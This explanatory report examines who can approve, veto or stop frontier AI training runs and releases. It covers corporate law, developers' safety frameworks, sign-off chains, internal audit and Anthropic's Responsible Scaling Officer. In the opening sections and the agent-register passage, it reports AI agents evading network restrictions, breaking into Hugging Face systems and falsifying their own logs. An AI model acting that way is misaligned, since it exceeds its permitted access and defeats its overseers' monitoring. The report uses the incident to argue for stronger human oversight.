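# Who may approve, veto or stop frontier AI training runs and model releases: company rules and the case for a legal mandate

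## The decisions at stake and who holds them today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and software, carry out research tasks and increasingly act on computers without a person directing each step. The handful of companies that build these models, known as frontier developers, decide when to start training a new model, when their own staff may use it, when to release it to customers and which safeguards to include. They make most of these decisions under rules they wrote themselves.

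That arrangement came under strain in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount the episode in *Who Can Say No?* and ask who, inside or outside a developer, had the power to prevent it. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation, and within hours OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable models may become.

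### From the first training run to the last safeguard

A model passes through at least six decisions, and they differ most in what the company can still undo afterwards.

The first decision is whether to start the main training run, or pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of data through the model to set its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Until the run starts, the company can change its mind and lose only time. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic did this in November 2026, moving the pretraining of its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its makers intend. According to Amodei's statement in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays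 Claude update* (2026), no incident had forced the delay, and he was prepared to extend it. After the start, a company can still halt the run and delete the weights, though it loses the money it spent on computing. It cannot delete a stolen copy, so the security of the weights has to be part of the decision to start training.

Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Here too the developer can stop and go back to an earlier saved version, but that does not undo what the model did to other people's computers in the meantime. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp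 what it meant until an audit in July, so for about two months OpenAI could have stopped the activity, but no one there knew there was a reason to. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier.

The next decision is whether to deploy a model internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, above all for AI research, and perhaps never to release some of them. That was a forecast, and they acknowledge that the public knows little about internal use. A company can withdraw a model from its staff in minutes, but it will find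 it harder to withdraw the code the model has written or the ideas it has contributed to its successor. Amodei proposes a waiting period between the end of a frontier model's training and its first use in making later models more capable. Anthropic is trying out 14 days, and he wants a law to set 60 to 90.

A limited release gives selected customers access to the model. As long as the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot take back what the customer has already obtained, such as a working attack on a piece of software or a large set of answers that a rival can use to train its own model.

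General release lets anyone use the model. The company can later switch off a hosted service, but if it has published the weights, copies sit on machines it does not control. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a supervisor can then no longer be placed inside a company to oversee the model. Press accounts often confuse release with earlier decisions. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described Anthropic's November step as a pause in general release, while ANI described it as a later start to pretraining. A later start also delays release, but the two decisions come months apart and different people may make them.

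The last decision, which safeguards to keep around a model, recurs for as long as the model is in use. Developers can loosen or tighten safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts, at any time. A company can restore a filter the day after removing it, but it can't undo what users did in between. Leaving safeguards alone is also a decision, because people outside the company find new tools and methods of attack, and a safeguard that was enough at launch may fail a year later even if the model hasn't changed. These changes happen without a launch, so a rule that covers only new models would miss them.

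OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's decisions into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and argue that an irreversible step can be controlled only if someone can prevent it beforehand. Earlier reviews matter more, because someone who can only refuse general release cannot prevent the theft of weights, an escape during training or months of internal use.

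### Recommending, approving, vetoing, overriding, stopping

Companies describe the people who review these decisions in a loose vocabulary of "oversight" and "review". Five separate powers lie underneath it.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder objects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Advise the people who decide | They may go ahead anyway |
| Approve | Give a consent that the decision needs | Nothing happens until the consent comes |
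| Veto | Block a decision by refusing | The decision fails, whatever others think |
| Override | Reverse what management or a reviewer has decided | The higher body's choice replaces the earlier one |
| Stop | Halt a training run or a model already in use | Work under way ceases |

Anyone whose approval is required also has a veto, because they can withhold approval. If they do nothing, the decision is blocked, whereas a decision subject only to a veto goes ahead unless someone objects. This difference matters particularly when a company is short of time. A board's power to override others adds a protection if it can reverse a release, but removes one if it can reverse a reviewer's refusal. The power to stop a run or release is the most demanding to hold, because the holder has to learn of a problem in time to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not credit a stop authority until someone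 has used it or tested it under independent observation.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise on decisions. Under the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* published in April 2025, this group of senior staff "oversees" the company's policy on severe risks and makes expert recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject". A companion post, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, states that the group may recommend anything from approving a deployment to requiring stronger protections, and that the leadership then makes the final decision. Formally, the group holds only the first power in the table. Its recommendations can still carry weight, since an executive who rejects one and turns out to be wrong will have to explain the decision. But that weight depends on who the executive is and whether anyone outside the discussion learns of the advice.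 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, by contrast, has a power of approval.

### Who decides when no special rule exists

Even when a developer has no safety policy, company law determines who may make each of these decisions. Section 141(a) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, gives control of a corporation's business and affairs to its board of directors, or to others acting under the board's direction. According to Open Casebook, every American state has an equivalent provision, and shareholders have no right to run the business day to day, so although they can vote directors out, they cannot order a training run to end.

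Boards meet a few times a year and delegate the supervision of training runs. Section 142 leaves the titles and duties of a company's officers to its bylaws or a board resolution, so the statute does not list matters that belong to the chief executive. Any authority the chief executive has over training and release comes from the board, which can take it back. The chief executive hands parts of that authority to the heads of research, security and product. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, explains that the board also hires and fires the executives.

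If the chief executive sets up a safety committee of employees, the committee has only the authority that the chief executive gives it, and it loses that authority when he or she changes the policy. A committee of directors can have much more authority, because Section 141(c) allows a board to give it nearly all of the board's own powers, with a few exceptions such as changing the bylaws. A company can go further, since Section 141(a) lets its certificate of incorporation, the founding charter, assign board powers to other people. American company law therefore permits a strong internal veto over AI models but does not require one.

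Courts do not fill the gap either. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that later proves unwise, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted carefully and in good faith. A board that approves a risky release after reading the evidence would ordinarily have that protection. But directors may not cause a company to break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it complies with applicable regulations. This limit supports the case for legislation, because the rule could protect directors who ignore the company's own safety policy but not directors who ignore a statute.

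### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier developers have added written policies to this default. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do when those risks grow. Companies' names for it include "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve that companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

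Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the company defines in advance. Reaching one triggers a stronger safeguard or a higher level of approval. For example, if a model can give a certain degree of help with a cyberattack, the company must have a certain protection in place, and it should pause if it cannot. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The threshold therefore determines which of the six decisions the rule covers and how strict it is.

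Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, found that most of the twelve frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto on significant actions such as pausing development, and use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The best result was 34%, for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The scores compare written commitments with a demanding standard that SaferAI itself helped to define, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Still, outsiders have little besides these documents to show them who could block a training run or release.

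### A company's own rule and a legal one

A safety framework binds a company only until the company changes it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and with its Astra model close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was tightening its controls at the time, and a policy that nobody could revise would soon be useless in such a fast-changing field. But companies can also loosen their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that appeared to do so without clear justification, and noted that when companies publish no log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework.

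A legal mandate would set a rule that the company cannot change on its own. A legislature can write the rule into a statute, an agency can issue it as a regulation under powers granted by statute, or an authority can make it a condition of a licence without which the activity is illegal. Each route allows for penalties, from fines to loss of the licence. California's SB 53 combines company rules with legal enforcement by providing for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates the framework it wrote and published. Some developers have responded by keeping two documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including where it goes beyond those requirements, and the company remains free to rewrite it.

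Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer first publish who holds each power, then sign a private contract giving an independent supervisor the authority to stop certain actions, and finally come under a law that makes the arrangement last. They ask only for publication now, because one company can do that without slowing down or waiting for its rivals.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most developed voluntary rules, no longer claim that such rules are enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," a passage thezvi quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI wants common standards because of competition. It paused training to its own detriment, without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και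 δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how common standards would be enforced or what role governments would play.

People who want a law disagree about who should have the power to refuse a training run or release. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei would let public authorities block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk or fell short of the safety standard for its level of capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports on a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, under which no one could approve such a system. A narrower mandate would leave the decision with the company but regulate how the company makes it. The law would require a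 written chain of approvals, a named person who alone can block a training run or release, and a board that can reverse management's decisions. Regulators would then have to choose which of the six decisions need that person's approval, and what happens to a company that goes ahead without it.

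## Written sign-off chains

A sign-off chain is an ordered list of named people or bodies who must each approve a decision in writing before it takes effect, so any of them can veto it. For a frontier model, the decision might be to start a reinforcement learning run, to let staff use the model or to sell access to it.

### From the evidence to the reader

The chain starts with those who assemble the evidence, usually the staff who test the model for dangerous abilities and those who build its safeguards. Their findings have to reach someone who can act on them. Under Amazon's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the testing team reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the team developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president runs the team whose work the report may halt, so there is good reason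 to include the other two.

The evidence behind a sign-off also has to concern the version being released. Developers often keep adjusting a model after they test it, and a signature based on last month's version gives little assurance about the one customers will get. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a cryptographic check that the version the company tested is the version it deployed.

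Next, someone has to argue against going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues want this challenge to come before the decision, from a person whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome. They would protect that person from punishment, as Toyota protects assembly-line workers who pull a cord to stop production. The record then shows whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. Dissent written up only after the decision can prove that someone objected, but it cannot change the decision.

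One identifiable person then decides. Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone senior enough for the signature to mean something, like the executives who certify a listed company's accounts. They do not accept a committee, a function or a job title as the owner of a decision, because responsibility spreads so thinly across a committee that no member has to explain what it did. Naming one person is harder at the top of a company, where a board acts by vote. A board that approves a release would need to record how each director voted, or name one director to answer for the decision.

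If a bad outcome alone can end the career of the one person named as a decision's owner, people will sign only what is easy to defend, like the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge how the owner reached the decision: whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. An owner could pass this review after a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not after ignoring a warning without giving a written reason. They concede that this only narrows the problem, since a complex failure can't always be traced to one decision or one person.

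All of this goes into a decision record, which the company has to write before it acts. The proposed record covers five matters:

- the people who assembled the evidence
- any objection raised in advance, with its author and content
- the person who made the decision
- whether the company could still halt or reverse it
- the outcome

The fourth entry makes the signer consider how much the company could still take back. Only the fifth entry can be filled in later. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require records of choices made long before launch, such as which tests to run, which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. A final signer who sees none of those choices may be approving something that others have in effect already decided.

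Some approvals stay in effect after the signer has moved to another job, such as approval for an AI agent to run on a schedule. The same paper proposes a register of agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate monitoring system would log the agents' activity, because the agents in the incident that OpenAI uncovered in July had falsified their own logs. An expiry date would also suit release approvals, because safeguards become outdated.

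As a last step, Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the full record to an outside supervisor, a body that does not yet exist, and a summary to the public. The summary would state that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep challengers' names private so that junior staff could object safely, but the summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. A company could withhold details for a stated reason and period, but could not conceal that the record exists.

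They set a separate test for what a company tells the public about its arrangements as a whole. The company must name an owner, give the date on which the arrangement took or will take effect, publish a number that someone else can measure, and identify a stop that someone has already used or tested. If nobody has used or tested one, the company must say so. A statement that the company "maintains robust oversight" would fail all four requirements. A company could pass by writing that its head of research, whom it names, has been able to refuse training runs since 1 March, has ruled on forty proposals, six of which changed after a challenge, and has not yet stopped a run.

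Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on how many decisions changed after a challenge than on any other number a company might publish. That figure is ambiguous, because a high count could reflect vigilant reviewers or careless proposals, and managers could raise it by submitting drafts they expect to amend. The researchers base their case for the record on analogies with older professions and on theories of accountability, and accept that these do not establish that it would work. They have not tried it out at an AI developer. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

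### What each extra signature adds

Anyone who approves projects can err by accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses how an organisation's structure changes the way these errors combine. It compares hierarchies, where a project has to pass one level after another, with polyarchies, where several people can each accept a project on their own. A sign-off chain is a hierarchy in this sense.

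If each signer independently approves a safe model with probability *p* and an unsafe one with probability *q*, then all *n* signers in a chain approve a safe model with probability *pⁿ* and an unsafe one with probability *qⁿ*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.3.

| Rule | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 90% | 30% |
| Two signers, both must approve | 81% | 9% |
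| Three signers, all must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Three signers, any two are enough | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Three signers, any one is enough | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Three mediocre reviewers make a strict filter when all of them must approve a model. Each alone would let through almost a third of unsafe models, but together they let through about one in 37. They also block more than a quarter of the safe ones. The bottom row shows a company where a product manager can take a proposal to whichever reviewer seems most willing. That company has the same number of reviewers but approves 24 times as many unsafe models.

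How many signers a chain should have depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) worked out the best size for each type of organisation by weighing the two errors against each other and the gains from more evaluation against its expense. In the example above, if one model in ten is unsafe, adding a third signer is worthwhile only if approving an unsafe model does at least twelve times as much damage as blocking a safe one, before counting the signer's time. For a fourth signer the ratio rises to about 35. The ratio for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would easily exceed both thresholds. The ratio for a small change to a content filter probably would not, so a rule that required the same long chain for every decision would waste effort on most of them.

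These figures assume that signers judge independently, which is probably untrue in a real company because the second signer knows that the first has approved. If the second signer copies the first signer 80% of the time and forms a separate judgment the other 20%, the chance that both approve an unsafe model is 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 25.8%, compared with 9% for two independent signers. The second signature then reduces the risk by about four percentage points instead of 21. If every later signer copies the one before at the same rate, a company needs nine signatures to match two independent ones.

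Signers can also make the same mistake without copying each other, because they all read the same test report. Suppose the tests miss the danger in one unsafe model in ten, and signers who see a clean report treat the model as safe. Three signers who otherwise judge independently will then approve 9.7% of unsafe models, more than three times the earlier figure. Most of these are models whose danger the tests missed, and a fourth signer reading the same report would catch few of them. A second team running different tests would help the company more.

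Resubmission also weakens a chain. If managers can resubmit a rejected model unchanged until it passes, and the signers judge it afresh each time, an unsafe model with a 2.7% chance of passing on the first attempt has a 24% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Signers who know the history are less likely to let such a model through, so a decision record should include refusals and earlier attempts as well as the final approval.

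A rule requiring three signatures therefore does not ensure three independent judgments. To make the judgments more independent, a company could have each signer write down a view before seeing the others', give at least one signer evidence from a separate team, and choose signers who do not all report to the executive who wants the release. The challenger whom Rosenbacke and colleagues describe also helps, since a written objection gives later signers something to consider besides the earlier approvals.

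### Checking that the company followed the chain

Listed companies and banks normally have an internal audit function, a team that tests the company's controls, including whether staff follow internal rules. It reports to the board, which keeps it independent of the managers whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues, in work for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, set out how a frontier developer could build one. They divide its audits into three layers: the model itself; the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring; and governance, which covers sign-off chains, release gates, escalation and the use of overrides.

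An auditor first asks whether the chain would work if everyone followed it, then whether people do follow it. Gomez and colleagues suggest several tests for the second question. The auditor reads unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee to see whether any deployment went ahead despite a documented objection or an unresolved safety concern. The auditor also checks actual deployments for breaches of the company's stated risk limits or exceptions to them, and looks for cases in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision. If it never did so over several years, either the proposals were all sound or the framework had no influence on them, and the auditor would have to read the individual records to find out which.

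These tests start from documents, so they can miss decisions that nobody recorded. An auditor can instead use computing logs and the history of changes to the training code to list the runs and releases that took place, then ask for the signed approval behind each one. Any run without an approval is a breach, even if the file of approvals looks complete.

Organisations usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases. They still consider a yearly cycle adequate for governance, because decision rights change more slowly than models do. For emergencies, such as a deployment without the required safety sign-offs, they propose rapid reviews that give more limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Customers will have had the model for weeks by the time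 such a review ends, so its main use is to prevent the next breach.

Governance audits are the cheapest of the three kinds and disrupt development least, because auditors rely mainly on interviews and documents. That reliance also means they can miss technical failures. In 2017, the American credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that its staff had not patched. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that every signer at an AI company signed in the right order without learning that the tests they relied on were weak. Gomez and colleagues therefore want governance audits to run alongside the other two kinds.

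The auditors' independence matters too. Employees know the company and can see sensitive material safely, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company may hesitate to share some of its most closely guarded information with it. The study recommends a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. It is a design study based on auditing standards and practice in other industries, not a report on an audit of a frontier developer. Few developers have publicly committed to anything similar. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve safety frameworks in December 2025 and gave seven of them, including OpenAI's and Meta's, zero for internal audit. The highest score was Microsoft's 50%.

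### What developers have put in writing

That rating is the most detailed public comparison of what companies have written about their chains. The researchers scored each framework on each criterion in fixed steps from 0% to 100%, with 0% for no mention, 25% for partial treatment and 75% for substantial detail. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute them one by one. A full score would not show that the process a company describes is a good one.

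The scores below cover five developers whose rules have had less attention than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, plus those two for comparison. They apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic, for one, replaced its framework in February 2026.

| Developer | Protocol for go/no-go decisions | Named owners for risks | People who can challenge management | Internal audit | Board committee overseeing risk |
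|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Naver | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 10% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 90% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols, the strongest result on decision-making. Yet the researchers found that most frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Both can be true if a company describes its tests, thresholds and review stages in some detail but leaves the final decision to "leadership". Outsiders would then know what the company considers before a release but not whose refusal could prevent one.

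Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who makes decisions. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might be involved. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The company may have kept the same councils, but readers can't tell from the new text which body to ask why it approved a model. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk its model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

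Meta had clearer criteria for its decisions and committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed. But its threshold applied only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched a rival's dangerous abilities might never reach the step where someone had to refuse it. The framework mentioned a decision-making leadership team and outside experts the company consults "where relevant". The researchers found no board committee with a role in these decisions.

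Microsoft came closest to naming owners. It gave designated senior executives authority over risks and placed the framework under its ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit. It is unclear whether its auditors would examine the judgments about AI risk or only check that staff had completed the procedure. Microsoft scored zero for designating people to challenge management.

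xAI's rules were the loosest of the five. In a draft from February 2025 the company wrote that it "would" take various steps, and in the August version it wrote that it "may". It kept the option of temporarily shutting down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable", without binding itself to do so. An employee who wanted to stop a release could not have pointed to a rule requiring it.

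Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approves changes to the policy and receives reports on models, but it has no dedicated risk committee. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%. Under Naver's framework, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. On paper, this gives the board more power than one that may review decisions management has already made. But Naver scored only 10% for reporting on risk to senior management and the board, and 10% for having people who can challenge management. Its directors may have little to judge by except the account of the managers who want approval, in which case the board's approval adds little to management's.

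## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives the power of approval to an employee rather than a board committee. Since 2023, it has had a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves certain decisions about models under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. On paper, the officer resembles the named veto holder that a legal mandate would require.

The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. It was apparently still in force in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than an August risk report.

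### Six duties and a joint decision

The officer is a designated member of staff with these duties:

1. proposing changes to the policy when it needs them
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it commits enough resources
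5. receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
6. making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

The second duty looks like a veto. The first and sixth also matter, because they let the same person propose rules and interpret them. The officer alone can reinterpret the existing wording, but changing it requires approval from the board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that selects some of Anthropic's directors.

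Most of the formal process concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models, including some that only its own staff use. It describes their dangers and the safeguards around them, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues look for gaps in the evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans.

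The two executives do not have to share the report with the board and the Trust until they have approved it. They must then include their decisions and the internal criticism. The directors can still use their ordinary authority to reverse the decision, but the procedure gives them no chance to object first. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the total number of employees at roughly 5,300. Before version 3.4, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the report.

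The chief executive and the officer need the explicit approval of both the board and the Trust for a Risk Report if the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, so either body can block it. Anthropic makes this argument when it wants to go ahead because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway and its own add little danger. The extra step is sensible, since every developer can point to its rivals in this way and all of them can end up taking risks that none would defend alone. If the argument plays even a partial role and the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic must also publish more analysis, including a comparison with competitors. But the policy has no test for a "major" role, and the two executives making the argument are the people best placed to judge whether it plays one.

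Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not assign anyone to approve these analyses. For a release between reports, the officer's power therefore depends only on the officer's second duty and on the meaning of "relevant" decisions, which the officer decides.

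### What a refusal would do

If the officer refuses to approve a release and the chief executive wants to go ahead, Anthropic's policy has no procedure for breaking the deadlock. The natural reading of a joint determination is that both must agree, so either can stop the release, but the policy does not explicitly bar a release without the officer's consent. A chief executive could argue that approval is one of the officer's tasks, and that the company's ordinary chain of command settles disputes about how an employee performs it.

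The board might never hear of a dispute between the two executives. They must notify the directors after they approve a Risk Report, but not after a refusal. If the officer gave way under pressure, the record would show an approval.

The policy doesn't protect the officer's job either. It has no rules on who appoints or dismisses the officer, no fixed term and no duty to tell the board or the Trust when the post changes hands. A chief executive would normally make these appointments and dismissals unless the board reserves them for itself. The officer's refusal is less effective if the chief executive can respond by appointing someone more willing.

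The policy also does not bar the officer from holding another executive post, and both known holders have done so. The first was co-founder Sam McCandlish. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and another co-founder, would succeed him. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* described the change as putting a new person in charge of enforcement. Version 3.4 of the policy does not name the current holder.

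A co-founder has advantages in the post because he knows the technology, has influence with the chief executive and is hard to push aside. But a chief science officer has a professional interest in research he may have to halt, and any co-founder has a financial one. According to NPR, each of the seven co-founders held shares worth more than $20 billion after Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, and legal experts told the broadcaster that the demands of being a public company could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic applies a stricter standard to external reviewers of its Risk Reports, who must have no financial interest in the company. That condition would disqualify both McCandlish and Kaplan.

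An officer whom the chief executive overruled could perhaps use the policy's system for reporting breaches. Staff may report possible noncompliance, anonymously or by name, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients, but the policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person who made the report, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, whether or not it found them justified. It must promptly tell the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may choose to tell the public.

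In early 2026, Anthropic widened this system by adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to the update log on its policy page (Anthropic (2026)). It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns. These protections help most when someone has broken a definite rule, and the policy has contained fewer definite rules since February 2026.

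### From a promise to pause to a weighing of risks

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy. The early ones used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered packages of safeguards that became stricter as models grew more dangerous.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; replaced fixed tests with a broader case that a model is far from danger; expanded the officer's duties |
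| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold; split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise with public goals, Risk Reports and conditional terms for pausing |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold; noted that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
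| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again; limited who receives unredacted reports |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) broke with the company's earlier policy. Under the May 2025 edition, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and tested the model again to confirm that it needed nothing stronger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger that would stop training at a certain threshold unless the company could be certain of safety. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams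 and Freund of the governance institute GovAI, called the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

The promise was worded unconditionally, but Anthropic could always amend it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Anthropic employee Karnofsky points out that earlier versions expressly warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was giving up its freedom to change course.

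Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, and if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. The careful company also loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

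The second reason is a change in the rules. Anthropic found that specifying the safeguards for future models years in advance was too rigid, so the recommendations now call for a strong argument that a model is safe, in whatever form fits the evidence at the time. The company admits that two developers may have very different ideas of a strong argument.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises in its earlier policy that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence, but he sees flexibility as its basic design principle, so he pays less attention to its exact wording than he normally would.

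Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. Karnofsky's reply shows that Anthropic had reserved the right to change course, so careful readers had notice. It doesn't show that the promise was worthless, since a company that publicly withdraws a commitment faces consequences that a company with no commitment avoids. Anthropic also withdrew the promise while facing competition, which is when an outsider would most want it to hold.

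The change also weakened the officer's position. Under version 2.2, an officer who thought a safeguard inadequate could cite a rule that forbade going ahead without an adequate one. Under version 3.4, the officer must persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the chief executive can reply that rivals will build the same thing.

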